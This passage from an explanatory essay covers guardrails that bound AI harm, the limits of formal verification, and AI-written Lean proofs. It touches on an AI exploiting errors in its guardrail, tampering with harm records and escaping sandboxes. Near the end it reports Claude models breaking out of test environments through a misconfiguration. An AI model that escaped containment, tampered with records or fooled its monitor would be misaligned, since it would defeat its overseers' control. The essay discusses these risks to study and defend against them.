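The theories must form a list, which may be infinite, and the true one must be on it with a prior above zero. The calculation also assumes exact posteriors. The data need not be independent, which matters because an AI's own actions change what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent data from an unchanging source. After enough observations, the guardrail can use the single theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. In the example, that theory is C, so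 the bound is again 20%. But the theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

The condition about the true theory is the most demanding. With a million theories that start out equally likely, 99% assurance requires $\alpha$ to be below $10^{-8}$, so even very implausible theories stay in the set. The theorem provides no guarantee if the true theory is missing from the list.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated game. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten actions on each of up to 25 turns. Each action has ten features that are on or off, and a hidden pattern of ten on-off values determines which features earn points. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns counts as a theory. The score includes random noise, and if the score exceeds a set level on any turn, the game "explodes" and the episode ends. The agent therefore risks an explosion by seeking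 high scores, much as profit can conflict with safety.

The experiment used 10,000 episodes for each setting. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion and earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the cautious guardrail performed much like one that used the average prediction, and in some settings it had both more explosions and lower scores. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that the cautious guardrail is better than averaging at the settings where an agent could get much done.

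Risk accumulates across actions even when the risk of each one is limited. A guardrail given the true pattern still allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. If every action carried exactly that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns would be $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action. An AI agent that takes millions of actions would need a far lower limit.

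The obstacles are larger outside the simulation. The agent in the game could calculate exactly with 1,024 theories, but a realistic guardrail would have to approximate its posteriors with a neural network, and the AI proposing the actions might learn to exploit that network's errors. However, Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such approximations can improve with more computing power. If so, the guardrail could become safer as the AI becomes more capable.

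The record of harm is another weak point. Suppose one theory holds that a variable is 1 when harm occurs, and another that it is 1 when someone records harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so evidence cannot separate them. If the recording fails, the evidence starts to favor the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ low enough to keep both theories and treating tampering with the records as a harm, so that the AI avoids even the first instance.

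### What a proof leaves open

Even though the tank proof is correct, the factory could still have an accident, in part because the specification might leave out a harm. It does not mention the tank running dry, so a gatekeeper that never opened the valve would satisfy it even if an empty tank ruined a batch of medicine. A specification for a general-purpose model could leave out many more harms. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, and deciding what risk is acceptable through public deliberation. Each of these helps, but a distribution over specifications is itself a set of estimates about what people mean by harm.

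The world model might also be inaccurate. If the sensor reads 3 liters low, the gatekeeper can open the valve at a true level of 95 liters, and the tank could reach 103. A valve that sticks open would be worse, and no rule about when to close it would help.

Finally, the system in use might differ from the one that engineers analyzed. If a technician raises the cutoff from 92 to 95 liters, perhaps unaware that a proof exists, the proof no longer applies. Ammann notes that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Even if the source code matches, both the compiler that turns it into machine instructions and the hardware can introduce flaws. ARIA wants its teams to state which of these layers they have trusted without verifying.

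Together, these gaps put a limit on what anyone can conclude about the real world. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of harm when all the assumptions hold, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + P(\text{at least one assumption fails}).$$

A proof can reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero, but the remaining bound on risk then comes entirely from an assessor's estimates. Suppose the assessor gives a 0.5% chance that the specification misses a serious harm this year, a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and a 0.2% chance that the deployed system differs from the verified one. These add up to an upper bound of 1.7% on the yearly risk.

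The proof is still worth having because it changes what the assessor needs to estimate. Instead of judging how often an opaque neural network will overfill a tank, the assessor mainly has to estimate how often sensors misread and valves stick, and factories have records of both. For a chatbot, the assessor would have to estimate how people use its answers, and there are few records of that. Proofs therefore help most where the rest of the system is already well understood.

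Much of the risk in cybersecurity can remain even when software is proved secure. ARIA cites estimates that attacks made purely through software account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that depend on things like phishing and compromised suppliers. If every program were free of exploitable flaws, purely software attacks would no longer work, and attackers would probably put more effort into the other kinds.

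### What cheaper proofs change

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. According to ARIA, the proof of seL4, a small operating system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years. In 2025, researchers gave general-purpose language models thousands of specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean, a language and proof checker that mathematicians also use.

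By September 2026, AI could produce far larger proofs. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to put the whole argument into a form that a computer could check. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that built the platform they used, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Lean's main mathematical library. Anthropic says the agents generated about six billion tokens, the word fragments that models write in.

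Lean checks each step of a proof with a small core program, the kernel, so nobody has to trust the agents or read the 13 million lines. Because the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, a developer could use a model it does not fully trust to write verified safety software, provided the specification comes from somewhere else.

That condition was easy to meet for Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and a program confirmed that it matched the version already in Lean's library. Mathematicians have agreed on that statement for centuries, and it concerns only numbers, so it needs no world model. But the claim "This model will not help anyone start an epidemic" has no agreed formal statement, and another six billion tokens of computation would not settle what it should mean. Whether it is true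 also depends on what laboratories, criminals and governments do.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, drew a similar distinction. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do. In AI safety, too, proving things gets faster, and the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs multiply, and ARIA is spending part of its money on tools that help people examine them.

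A proof's guarantee also assumes that the proof checker is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in an optional Lean feature that runs compiled code to speed up a proof. A certain piece of text was empty in Lean's ordinary evaluator but contained words in the compiled code. Lean accepted both results, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so the researchers could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

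Claude's proof did not depend on that feature, since it used only Lean's three standard axioms. But ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to keep finding such flaws, because a false proof is approved just like a real one. ARIA therefore lists proof checkers among the software its teams could verify.

### Fixed guarantees and estimates together

If proofs can cover only part of a system, Touzet and colleagues use their comparison of five industries to decide which part. Those industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) all combine fixed guarantees with probabilities. In aviation, for example, the rule against catastrophic single failures is a fixed guarantee, and the limit per flight hour is a probability.

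Touzet and colleagues want AI governance to use both probabilistic risk assessment and fixed guarantees. Under their proposal, regulators would require developers to build risk models, independent experts would audit those models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for use. Fixed guarantees would cover the most severe risks. Touzet and colleagues concede that current AI models are too opaque to support strong guarantees. The probabilistic part of the proposal is therefore further along for now. They call for research into components that engineers can verify and internal mechanisms that people can interpret.

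Some fixed guarantees are possible sooner for the software around a model. The table lists the main candidates, drawn largely from ARIA's call and Ammann's plan.

| Part of the system | What a proof could show | State of the work in 2026 | What would still need an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system core beneath a sandbox | Programs cannot exceed their permissions | Done for small systems such as seL4 | Hardware flaws, badly chosen permissions |
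| Network gateways and access control | Only authorized devices can connect | Proofs exist for parts of some protocols | Stolen credentials, insiders |
| Software that runs the model | One customer cannot read another's data or alter the model | A target for new projects | Physical attacks, insiders |
| Code that a model writes | The code meets its specification | Feasible for many small programs | Whether the specification is right |
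| Small neural networks that control machines | The machine stays within safe limits | Methods exist for simple systems | Whether the world model is accurate |
| Answers and actions of a large language model | Nothing comparable yet | No adequate specification | Nearly everything |

The first row has the best practical record. In a US military research program, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained red-team attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

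For neural controllers, engineers often look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. One kind is a function that assigns a number to every state of the machine. If the number can never rise while the machine runs, and every dangerous state has a higher number than the starting state, the machine can't reach a dangerous one. AI can search for such a function, and a simple program can check it. The method needs a precise list of dangerous states, which exists for a robot arm but not for a conversation.

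A safety case could combine guarantees with estimates. Suppose an AI agent runs in a sandbox, and its yearly chance of escape is 2% through a software flaw, 1% through a configuration mistake and 0.5% through a person who gives it access. The total chance is at most 3.5%. If a proof rules out the software flaws, the total falls to at most 1.5%, and the developer has to reduce that by other means and estimate what is left.

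The break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests belong mostly to the second route, because a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. A proof that the sandbox software worked as designed would not have prevented them, but a proof that also covered the configuration might have, if the specification was "no connection to the public internet". One of ARIA's example projects covers configuration in this way, with a verified program that works out network settings from a written access policy so that a device can reach only what the policy permits. Someone would still have to write the correct policy for each test.
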